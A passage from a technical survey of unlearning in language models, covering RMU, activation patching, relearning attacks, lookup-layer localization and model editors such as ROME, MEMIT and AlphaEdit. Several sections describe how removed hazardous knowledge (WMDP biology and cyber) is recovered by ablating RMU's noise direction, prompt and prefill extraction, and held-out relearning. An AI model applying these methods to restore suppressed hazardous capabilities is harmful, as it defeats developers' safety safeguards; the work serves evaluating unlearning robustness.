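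Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, reverse the direction of the patch. They insert the unlearned model's stream into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how much the original's confidence in the right answer drops. They divide this by the drop caused by patching in the stream of a model that never saw the forget set. A ratio near 0 means that the unlearned model's stream still contains the fact, and a ratio of 1 means that it contains no more of the fact than the stream of the model that never saw the forget set. The score was good at distinguishing models that had seen the data from models that hadn't (0.971 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it measures only what reaches the stream. If a key edit stops the lookup layers from responding, the stream will lack the fact and the score will be close to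 1, even though every stored value is still in place.

### RMU adds noise to the stream

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with the WMDP benchmark, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains on the residual stream at one chosen layer instead of on the model's answers. The developer draws a random direction u once, at the start. Training then pushes the stream on hazardous text towards a large multiple of u and keeps the stream on harmless text where it was:

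$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h'_{\mathrm{forget}} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h'_{\mathrm{retain}} - h_{\mathrm{retain}} \rVert^2$$

Here h′ is the stream in the model being trained, h is the stream in the original model, c sets how far to push h′, and α sets the weight of the retain set. When asked a hazardous question, the trained model tends to produce gibberish, such as long runs of line breaks.

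In the version of Zephyr 7B that Li and colleagues released, only the output weights of the MLP in the sixth, seventh and eighth of 32 layers differ from the original. Judged by which weights changed, RMU is a value edit, but it has no step for finding the values that hold hazardous facts. It appears to change the values of neurons that are active on hazardous text so that they write noise into the residual stream. The noise then spoils the input to the 24 layers that follow. Those layers have the same weights as before, so whatever they store is still there, but retrieval is blocked because their keys no longer receive an input they can match.

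If the noise stops the model from answering, removing it should restore the answers. In 2024, researchers estimated the direction of the noise from the average difference between the residual streams of the original and unlearned Zephyr models on hazardous prompts. They then prevented the unlearned model from writing along that direction. The model became mostly coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% on its cyber questions. This test is less open to the objection against the coefficient experiment, because an average over many prompts doesn't contain the answer to any one of them.

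In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) partly recovered an unlearned model's biology accuracy without using the original model. They removed a single direction computed from the unlearned model's activations. On 891 biology questions not used in that computation, accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, compared with roughly 65% for the original Zephyr. The MMLU score stayed at about 56%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect.

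The same researchers also fed the original model's residual stream into the unlearned model after the sixth layer. Since RMU doesn't change the first five layers, this effectively undoes the edit in the sixth layer but leaves it in the other two. Accuracy rose from 31% to 63%, so the two layers that kept their edited values did little harm once the stream entering them came from the original model.

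Sharma and Trivedi's own, more cautious reading is that the original model's activations carried the answers into the unlearned model. Their evidence is a control in which the original model was given the options in a different order. The unlearned model then chose the correct letter for the reordered question 61% of the time, and the correct letter for its own question only 13% of the time. But replacing the stream at every position replaces the whole question, including the options. The control therefore shows which question the later layers were processing, but not which model's layers computed the answer. With 26 of the 32 layers still to run, the unlearned model's own layers could well have done much of that computation.

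Neither way of removing the noise recovers everything. The 2024 researchers suggested that the edited neurons had helped answer hazardous questions and stopped doing so when training made them produce noise. That would mean some knowledge was erased, but only in three layers. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive, and another possible explanation is that removing one direction leaves some of the noise behind.

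### What prompts can still bring out

Tests that change only the prompt don't import activations from another model, so the unlearned model has to supply the answer from its own weights. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used them to study which words in a question the answer depends on. They remove one token from the prompt and see how much less likely the model's answer becomes. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, token x_i contributes

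$$C(x_i, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

where the log probabilities are averages over the tokens of the answer. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the key words. When the researchers write that a model has lost "focus" on a word, they mean that its answer no longer depends on the word. They don't measure the weights that attention gives it.

One study applied six unlearning methods to three models, using news articles, the Harry Potter books and the biology part of WMDP. When a model still answered a news question correctly after unlearning, it relied on much the same key words as before in 70% of cases, compared with 35% when it had forgotten the answer. The gap was smaller for the books (50% against 28%) and smallest for WMDP (24% against 18%), where the multiple-choice format makes the key words less important.

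This pattern fits both blocked retrieval and erasure. A model with no stored answer about nurses' pay in Scotland will guess, and there is no reason for its guess to depend on the word "Scotland". In the second half of the study, which is more informative, Zhang and colleagues added a short instruction to focus on key words they had identified from the original model's correct answers. This brought back 51% of the forgotten answers for the news, 31% for the books and 54% for WMDP. Sampling several answers to the unchanged question recovered 34%, 15% and 31%.

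I would be careful with the WMDP figure in particular.

The researchers tried different subsets of key words in turn, and three independent guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 58% of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the results on news and books, where the model has to write the answer itself.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a simpler test on invented authors. The researchers gave an unlearned model a question and the opening of its answer, stopping just before the author's name. About 90% of the time, the model supplied the name it was meant to forget, although it rarely produced that opening unaided. The name wasn't in the prompt and would be very hard to guess, so it must still have been in the weights. In this case, unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing that leads up to the name.

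The steering experiment in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* also suggests that unlearning blocks retrieval rather than erasing stored values. The steering vectors helped recover forgotten facts. The researchers computed these vectors from text based on authors in the retain set, so the vectors could not have reintroduced those facts.

After unlearning by some methods, the model still recognises the subject, although the term "blocked retrieval" can suggest otherwise. Gradient ascent, for example, trains a model to predict the forget set worse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, reports that a model unlearned this way fails on both questions when one from the forget set is placed next to an unrelated one. The model must still recognise the forgotten material, because that material triggers the failure on the unrelated question. RMU also depends on recognition, since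 the model has to distinguish hazardous text from harmless text to add noise only to the hazardous text. In these cases, some keys still respond to the subject, but what happens after they respond has changed.

### Putting unlearned layers back into the original model

Guo, Wen and colleagues, in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, turn the findings of Hong and colleagues into a method. They argue that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers", which hide the knowledge in the rest of the network. Once these layers suppress the answer, the training signal has little reason to reach the layers where the knowledge is. Their method, KUnBR, takes the cover away during training:

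1. It unlearns the whole model with gradient difference, as a warm-up.
2. It groups neighbouring layers into blocks and ranks the blocks by the average size of their gradients on the forget set, which serves as an estimate of how much of the target knowledge each one holds. It leaves out any block containing the last two layers, whose large gradients probably reflect their role in producing output.
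3. It places one high-ranking block from the unlearned model into the original model, freezes all the other layers and runs gradient difference again. The original layers don't hide anything, so the block itself has to change.
4. It returns the block to the unlearned model and repeats the process with the next one.

Guo and colleagues tested the result with held-out relearning on Deeb and Roger's datasets. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the held-out facts before and after relearning.

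| Dataset | Original model | Gradient difference | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP without overlapping questions | 65.6% | 30.5% → 62.4% | 29.2% → 38.8% |
| Years of events | 63.2% | 25.9% → 68.3% | 25.9% → 36.0% |
| Invented people's birthdays | 99.3% | 64.9% → 80.2% | 36.9% → 43.9% |

The gradient-difference column is better evidence of suppression than the restoration experiment because training on other questions restored nearly all the lost accuracy on WMDP without using any activations from the original model. KUnBR without its re-insertion step is just gradient difference, so the last two columns show how much that step contributes. Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, since KUnBR took 17 minutes on the dataset of years and gradient difference took 20.

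KUnBR doesn't erase everything, though. Its 38.8% on WMDP after the attack is about four standard deviations above guessing, and on Zephyr the figure was 42.7%. The outcome also depends heavily on the settings. On the dataset of years, accuracy after the attack ranged from 15% to 50% as the researchers varied the number of blocks and the share they retrained. Even the 15% is not a good result, because it is well below guessing.

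Each block contains input weights, output weights and attention, so these results don't show whether KUnBR removes knowledge by changing keys or values. When Guo and colleagues re-inserted only the blocks nearest the output, accuracy on the forget set hardly fell. The facts therefore seem unlikely to be stored in the late layers, where Hong and colleagues found most of the unlearning effect.

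## Editing where a fact is looked up instead of where the answer is formed

If unrestricted training changes mainly the late layers, a developer can freeze them and train only the layers where the fact is looked up. The developer must first identify those layers, and the best-known method of locating facts in a model is a poor guide to where to edit.

### Tracing a fact from its answer

Causal tracing locates a fact by damaging the prompt and then repairing the model's processing one piece at a time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". On the intact prompt, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, the probability drops to 0.001. They then run the noisy prompt again, but overwrite one internal vector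 with its counterpart from the intact run. The tracing effect is the probability that comes back:

$$\text{effect} = p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r)$$

Here o is the correct answer, s̃ the noisy subject, r the rest of the prompt, and v the vector restored at token t and layer ℓ. A large effect means this vector carried information about the answer. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once.

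Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J gets right from CounterFact, a collection of short factual prompts that each come with a false alternative answer. They traced each fact, then tried to replace its answer at nine layers with ROME, which makes a value edit by changing the output matrix of one MLP layer. If location mattered, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

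Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since ROME scored above 96% in every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for methods whose scores varied more. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including one that lowers the probability of the true answer instead of inserting a false one, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

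Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream, which would explain why edits succeed far from where the model stores the fact. If so, an edit could suppress a fact without erasing it. They scored edits by the model's answers straight afterwards, which can't distinguish suppression from erasure, so their experiment doesn't show whether location matters for removing a fact.

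### Finding the lookup layers

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that developed KUnBR) uses the term "output tracing" for any method that selects components by their effect on the answer. These methods include causal tracing and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every component at once. The paper instead selects MLP layers by an intermediate result, which is whether they help write the fact into the residual stream.

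For athletes, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the stream after each layer to predict the athlete's sport. They then picked the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, close to the range the Google DeepMind team had found in Pythia.

CounterFact has too many different answers for such a classifier, so there they used path patching, which corrupts the connection between two chosen components and leaves the others intact. They did this in two steps:

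1. They corrupted the direct path from each attention head and MLP layer to the output, and measured the change in the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one. Components with a large effect form the extraction stage.
2. They corrupted the paths from each MLP layer to those extraction components. The MLP layers with the largest effect on the answer by this route are the lookup layers.

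Output tracing can miss the lookup layers because fact lookup is spread over half a dozen layers, while only a few components output the answer, so damaging one of those components affects the output more. Attribution patching gave its highest scores to late MLP layers in all three models. Causal tracing favored late layers less strongly, and on Gemma-2-9B it picked out some lookup layers. In a comparison on 16 CounterFact facts, the weights chosen by attribution patching included 60% of the extraction stage's MLP weights and 9% of the lookup weights. For causal tracing, the figures were 30% and 36%.

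### What happened when the lookup layers changed

Guo and colleagues ran most of their tests on edits that replace an answer. They trained the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 of 1,567 athletes, or to give the false alternative for 16 or 64 CounterFact facts. They also trained on facts to be kept and on ordinary text, to limit the damage. They updated only the selected weights, and the lookup, output-traced and random selections contained equal numbers of weights. For comparison, they trained every MLP layer in one baseline and the whole model in another.

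When the researchers asked about the edited facts in the format used for training, all the selections performed about equally well. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that where the edit is made hardly matters if the only test is whether the answer changes. Differences appeared on multiple-choice questions. On the athlete edits, averaged over the three models and both set sizes, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact. They were only slightly ahead when the task was to reassign all the players of one sport to golf.

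The team also tried removing facts without replacing them, by training the model to give "basketball" a low probability for every basketball player. The table shows the model's accuracy after this training.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original format | Facts to keep | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
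| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After editing guided by attribution patching, the model never answered "basketball" in the original format but still chose it 77% of the time on multiple-choice questions, so the edit had only suppressed the fact. Training the whole model, without trying to locate the fact, lowered the multiple-choice score to 20%. The lookup edit beat that baseline by less than nine points.

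Its 11% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. All the basketball players were in the forget set, so the model could lower its score by avoiding the word "basketball" whoever the question was about, without being penalised on the facts to be kept. The athlete edits don't have this weakness, because the players and their new answers came from all three sports.

### Relearning and probes

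To test held-out relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited by output tracing recovered up to 63% of the held-out facts, while models with edited lookup layers recovered about 20%. Guessing among the three sports would be right a third of the time, so the 20% doesn't suggest that the original facts survived. The models were probably still giving many of the held-out athletes their false sport.

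The contrast fits the two-stage account of recall. After an edit to the extraction stage, the lookup layers still write the true sport into the residual stream. Retraining on some athletes repairs components that the model also uses for the others, so it recovers the other athletes' sports too. If the edit is to the lookup layers instead, even a repaired extraction stage can extract only the false sport.

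However, this is stronger evidence against output tracing than for lookup editing, because the appendix describes the baselines as "competitive" in the relearning test. Those baselines include training the whole model, all MLP layers, or randomly chosen components. The smaller runs also test on only eight athletes, half of the 16, so each athlete moves the score by 12.5 points. With three models and two set sizes, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points, but it could explain the much smaller gaps between lookup editing and the baselines.

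The other tasks did not provide a second comparison either. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, which suggests that the attack was too weak. When the edit changed all the players of one sport to golf, every model recovered completely, as expected when the same answer is right for every player.

In a related attack, the team optimised a few extra input vectors to bring back the true answers for half of the edited facts and again tested on the other half. This mostly failed, except on the athlete edits in Gemma-2-9B. There, it recovered over 60% after output-traced edits, but under 40% after lookup edits and also after training all the MLP layers or the whole model.

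To see more directly what had changed, Guo and colleagues trained new probes on athletes they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes layer by layer. After output-traced edits, the probes still identified the true sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, accuracy for the true sport fell towards 0% across the layers and accuracy for the false sport rose towards 100%, mostly steadily. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all the MLP layers gave similar results.

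So the lookup edits did change what enters the stream, but the probes don't show whether they worked by changing keys or values. The researchers trained all three matrices of each selected MLP layer, so the edits may have overwritten the values that supplied "basketball", or changed the keys to make the athlete's name activate neurons that supply "baseball" instead, as in Qiu and colleagues' key edits.

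The relearning result doesn't show whether the edits changed keys or values either. If they changed keys, retraining on some of the facts should restore the others only if the facts share one block. These edits gave different athletes different false answers, so training may have redirected each athlete's keys separately and left the old values in place. Repeating the experiment with only the input weights trainable, and then only the output weights, would distinguish key edits from value edits.

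In another set of experiments, the team edited the model only by deleting weights (setting them to zero) and compared edits of equal size. Lookup edits again held up better than the others on multiple-choice questions. Output tracing needed far fewer deletions to bring accuracy in the original format to zero. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same work, also reports that automated localization led to smaller but much less robust edits. Blocking a few routes to the output apparently takes fewer changes than stopping the lookup, so a small edit is not necessarily precise.

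### The reply to Hase and colleagues

Guo and colleagues answer the earlier study by arguing that some localization methods guide edits better than others. They agree with Hase and colleagues about output tracing, since edits guided by it often did no better than training the whole model. They think lookup localization is different because it finds where the knowledge enters the residual stream.

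Hase and colleagues asked whether differences between individual facts predict the best layer to edit for each, whereas Guo and colleagues used one set of layers for a whole group of facts and judged the edits by robustness. Both conclusions can be right if the location of an edit matters little for changing an answer but a good deal for whether the old answer can be recovered. Even so, knowing where a fact is stored may not be enough to choose an edit, as *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) found with facts planted in known weights.

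Going from athletes to hazardous knowledge is a large step. An athlete's sport is a single word attached to a single name, and the probes worked because there were only three possible sports. They were unusable even on CounterFact. Path patching needs a right and a wrong answer to compare, and there is no obvious way to construct such a pair for a procedure or a piece of laboratory judgement. The selection is also coarse, since the lookup layers for the 16 CounterFact facts contained 1.13 billion weights. A model presumably uses many of the same weights to recall ordinary microbiology as it does to recall the knowledge a developer wants to remove.

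### Whether the located weights stay relevant during training

Any method that locates first and trains afterwards relies on a map of the model as it was before training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, examined how quickly such maps go out of date. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and repeatedly extracted the circuit for a task, meaning a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on it. To measure how far a circuit had moved, they added up the changes in the causal effect of every connection:

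$$D = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) \right|$$

where I is the effect on the output of intervening on the connection from component i to component j.

Attention circuits moved much more than MLP circuits in nearly every task. In Mistral, attention components moved 1.15 and 1.20 on two sets of factual questions, in the researchers' units, while MLP components moved 0.46 and 0.41. This is encouraging for lookup editing, which trains MLP layers. A layer's input and output matrices are separate components in the circuits, but the results combine them, so it isn't clear whether keys or values move more.

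Locating a stable circuit doesn't necessarily help. On arithmetic, training 800 located components worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from training fewer weights. They argue that the old map leaves out components the model would have come to use, and that freezing these hinders learning. In a preliminary test, they trained the whole model, extracted the circuit from the result, and used this later map to choose what to train in a fresh run. This worked clearly better on arithmetic.

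They suspect that localization has looked successful in unlearning because factual knowledge sits mainly in MLP layers, where the old map stays roughly right. Their test on WMDP's biology questions offers only modest support. Accuracy fell to 26.4% when they trained located components, 28.4% with random components and 31.5% with the whole model. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, general science questions the model was meant to keep answering, was 45.7%, 44.1% and 46.7%, in the same order. The two-point lead over random components on WMDP is small, and they measured these scores before any attempt to recover the knowledge. These results and the competitive baselines in the athlete experiments leave open how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights.

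The choice of layers is fairly repeatable. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) found that over three quarters of the modules selected by one localization method came from the same layers across different random seeds. But a consistent method can still choose the wrong layers, as attribution patching did when it favoured late layers in all three models.

### An edit that survives compression

Quantization can also undo an edit, even without an attacker. Developers often use it to compress a model before release by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 levels for a weight, so rounding usually erases a change much smaller than the gap between levels. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared the two sizes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gradient ascent over the whole model changed a typical weight by about 0.0000012, while the narrowest gap was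 about 0.00084, roughly 700 times larger.

Their method, MANSU, concentrates the changes in a few layers and makes them larger. It ranks MLP layers by their causal effect on the answers to forget-set questions and trains only the highest-ranked ones, skipping weights that especially affect the retained material. It then enlarges any change too small to survive the rounding. Training lasts at most 30 steps at a very low learning rate, so MANSU probably has to make most changes many times larger. Without this enlargement, accuracy on the biology questions was 51.3% instead of 43.0%.

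| Method | WMDP biology, before compression | After 4-bit compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, whole model | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |
| MANSU with random layers | 50.0% | 47.6% | 47.0% |

Gradient ascent lost part of its effect under compression, and it had already ruined the model. With MANSU, compression lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by another four points, or about four of the 100 test questions, but accuracy remained well above guessing. NPO, which trains the model to treat forget-set answers as undesirable, came close to MANSU on all three measures in this model. MANSU's advantage was clearer on Qwen-3-8B, but there the advantage was in retention. MMLU accuracy was 72.9% after MANSU and 49.2% after NPO, while MANSU only reduced biology accuracy from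 80.3% to 61.7%.

The version with random layers forgot less and lost ten more points on MMLU, which suggests that location matters, though this was one random draw. Sadhu and colleagues present this result as a rebuttal of earlier doubts about localization, and they list *Mechanistic Unlearning* among the papers with negative results. That is a misreading, because *Mechanistic Unlearning* reported negative results only for output tracing.

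By that paper's definition, MANSU uses output tracing, because it ranks layers by their effect on the answer. Its top five layers in Llama, counting from zero, were 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29, which include the model's last two. None of its top ten falls between layers 2 and 8, where Guo and colleagues found the lookup of athletes' sports in a closely related model. Biological knowledge may be looked up in other layers. If it is looked up in the same ones, MANSU has made a durable edit to the extraction stage, and surviving compression is little evidence that the edit would survive a relearning attack. Rounding removes small changes indiscriminately, whereas an attacker's training pushes the weights towards the old answers.

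To show that their method erases knowledge, Sadhu and colleagues measure the causal effect s of each connection in the original circuit before and after unlearning:

$$\mathrm{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e |s_e^{\text{before}} - s_e^{\text{after}}|}{\sum_e |s_e^{\text{before}}|}$$

A score near 0 is taken to mean that the circuit is intact, and a score near 1 that it has been dismantled. MANSU scored 1.14 on the biology questions, but SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 1.43 while cutting MMLU accuracy to 29.5%. General damage therefore raises the score too, so the evaluation also checks how much the rest of the model has changed. Even with that check, the score can't distinguish erasure from a key edit, because silencing neurons also removes the causal effect of their connections.

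## Erasing or overwriting stored values

Gradient descent can still change either keys or values when it trains only chosen layers. Model-editing methods instead leave the keys alone and calculate new output weights directly, usually to replace one fact with another. The same calculation can be used for unlearning if the replacement is "I don't know".

### Calculating new output weights

ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treats an MLP layer's output matrix as a lookup table. Let W be that matrix, arranged so that each column is one neuron's value, and let m be the list of coefficients that the layer computes at the last token of a subject's name. The layer then adds Wm to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

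1. It records the coefficient list m\* at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over texts that place different random openings before the name.
2. It searches by gradient descent for an output y\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. It changes W so that m\* produces y\*, while disturbing the outputs for other lists as little as possible.

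The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of M₀ be the coefficient lists for knowledge to keep, and Y₀ the outputs they give now. ROME solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W M_0 - Y_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W m^* = y^*$$

and the answer is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(y^* - W m^*)\,(C^{-1}m^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}m^*)^{\top} m^*}, \qquad C = M_0 M_0^{\top}$$

Nobody has a complete list of what a model knows, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

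The formula moves every value along the same direction, y\* − Wm\*, by an amount that differs from neuron to neuron. ROME spreads this correction over the layer's values so that the same list of coefficients produces the new total instead of the old one. It does not locate and erase the value that holds "Seattle".

MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the new facts into the same sum as the old ones:

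$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W M_0 - Y_0\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat W M_1 - Y_1\rVert^2$$

$$\Delta = R\,M_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + M_1M_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = Y_1 - W M_1$$

M₁ and Y₁ hold the coefficient lists and desired outputs for the new facts, Δ is the change to W, and C₀ is the Wikipedia estimate multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old knowledge counts. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two objectives is that ROME enforces the new fact exactly, while MEMIT fits it approximately by least squares. MEMIT also spreads the change roughly equally across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME inserted the same facts one by one.

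The two-neuron layer from earlier shows what such an edit can do to stored content. Its values were (2, 0) and (0, 2), and its coefficients equal its inputs: (1, 0) for the target, (0.8, 0.6) for the rewording and (0.6, 0.8) for the harmless prompt. Changing neuron 1's value alone could not spare the harmless prompt. An editor who may change both values can demand an output of (0, 0) on the target and no change at all on the harmless prompt, and only one pair of values meets both demands:

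$$v_1 = (0, 0), \qquad v_2 = (1.5, 2)$$

The edit removed the target content from neuron 1 but moved much of it to neuron 2. On the rewording, the layer now outputs (0.9, 1.2) instead of (1.6, 1.2), so more than half of the unwanted content remains. The unrelated input (0, 1), which never produced that content before, now produces it at a strength of 1.5. An edit confined to output weights can therefore fail to erase, and this one fails because it also has to preserve neighbouring knowledge. The edit also depends on recognition, as a key edit does, because the editor computed it for one particular list of coefficients.

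### Protecting other knowledge with a null space

MEMIT trades new facts against old ones, and over many rounds of editing the damage to the old ones adds up. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), forbids changes that would affect the knowledge to be kept. It multiplies each change by a projection matrix P chosen so that

$$P M_0 = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad (W + \Delta P)\,M_0 = W M_0$$

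The directions that P leaves open make up the null space: a change along them has no effect on any coefficient list in M₀. Within that space, AlphaEdit solves for the new facts and adds two penalties, one on large changes and one on changes that would disturb facts from earlier rounds:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta P)M_1 - Y_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P M_p\rVert^2$$

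M_p holds the coefficient lists of the earlier edits.

The guarantee is exact in theory but only approximate in practice. To find P, the method breaks M₀M₀ᵀ into independent directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the sampled knowledge uses it. Hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01 as unused. The sample is 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and the constraint doesn't directly protect knowledge that the sample misses.

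After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of CounterFact cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On facts about closely related subjects, which should not have changed, the model edited with AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit's null-space projection therefore did not prevent a loss of more than 20 points on these facts.

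Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same editing scores as the original paper at 2,000 edits, then continued editing. At 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer only 49% of the time, which is about chance. By 10,000, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. They suggest that the null space may fill up. GPT-J's results complicate that explanation, since it dropped to 48% at 5,000 edits but was back at 98% at 10,000, and further edits should not free up space in a full null space. They leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

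The method also failed on two of the newer models Suresh and Hariharan tried. Gemma-2-2B preferred the new answer in only 45% of cases, and Phi-3's score hardly changed after editing. They suspect the method failed on Gemma because a normalisation step after the MLP rescales the output, which breaks the assumption that a change to W reaches the residual stream unaltered. The edited models also often wrote incoherent text, though Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or the released code was responsible. For a developer removing a whole field of hazardous knowledge, the limit of a few thousand single facts may be the most serious of these problems.

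### Editors as unlearning methods

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit were built to insert new answers into a model. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them as ways to remove knowledge, using a refusal as the new answer. The forget set was 40 questions about real-world facts that Llama 2 7B had learned in pretraining. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces, from 0 to 1. The unedited model scored 0.82.

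| Method | Forget set | Forget set, reworded | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

ROME and MEMIT ruined the model. AlphaEdit beat both fine-tuning methods in all three columns. The ranking changed on invented contracts that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. AlphaEdit cut the forget score from 1.0 to 0.05, but the score on the contracts to be kept was only 0.25. Gradient difference had a forget score of 0.25 and scored 0.80 on the contracts to be kept. The invented contracts are very similar, so their coefficient lists may overlap far more than those of assorted world facts, and a Wikipedia sample would do little to protect the contracts to be kept.

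Since many questions can share one refusal, the researchers joined five questions into a single prompt and edited that. This brought the two older editors, ROME and MEMIT, up to about the level of AlphaEdit. On 80 questions, their combined scores for forgetting and retention, where 2 is ideal, rose to 1.62 and 1.63, compared with 1.64 for AlphaEdit. Gradient difference, an ordinary fine-tuning method, scored 1.60, so the editors' advantage over it was small.

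Useless answers can also get perfect scores on these measures. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago." Li and colleagues obtained better refusals by having the model draft one for each question before the edit. But a model that has learned to refuse may still store the author's name elsewhere, which can't be detected by measuring wording overlap.

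Developers often want to remove everything a model knows about a subject, but single-fact editors do this badly because their separate edits can change the weights in conflicting ways. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues address this in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026). Their method, CAE, collects facts about the entity from Wikidata and turns them into prompts and paraphrases. For each prompt, it finds a change to the residual stream that makes the model answer as if it did not know. A penalty keeps the altered streams close to their average. CAE then uses MEMIT's formula to write the changes into the output weights. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average scores over 100 separate removals.

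| Method | Questions about the entity | Questions about its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| NPO, whole model | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |

Both of the other editors in the table preserved more neighbouring knowledge than CAE, although Han and colleagues present CAE as better at this than earlier approaches. The fairest comparison for CAE is with NPO, which caused as much loss of neighbouring knowledge and less forgetting. AlphaEdit, the best editor in the previous table, caused much less forgetting here than the other methods, possibly because the entities resemble the Wikipedia facts that its constraint protects.

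CAE worked less well when a question didn't name the entity. The edit is tied to the coefficients at the last token of the name, and a question that describes the person without naming them may not produce those coefficients.

**A few examples.** ZeroUnlearn comes closer to literal erasure. In the version for small forget sets, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiply the output matrix from the left instead of adding to it:

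$$\hat W = P\tilde D\,W, \qquad Y_f^{\top}P = 0$$

The columns of Y_f are the layer's original outputs for the facts to be forgotten, and the method solves for D̃. Whatever D̃ is, P removes every component along those outputs, so the edited layer can no longer write in those directions for any input, including a reworded question. Because harmless inputs lose the same directions, the researchers restrict this version to small sets of facts. Fifty facts, for example, remove at most 50 directions from a space of several thousand.

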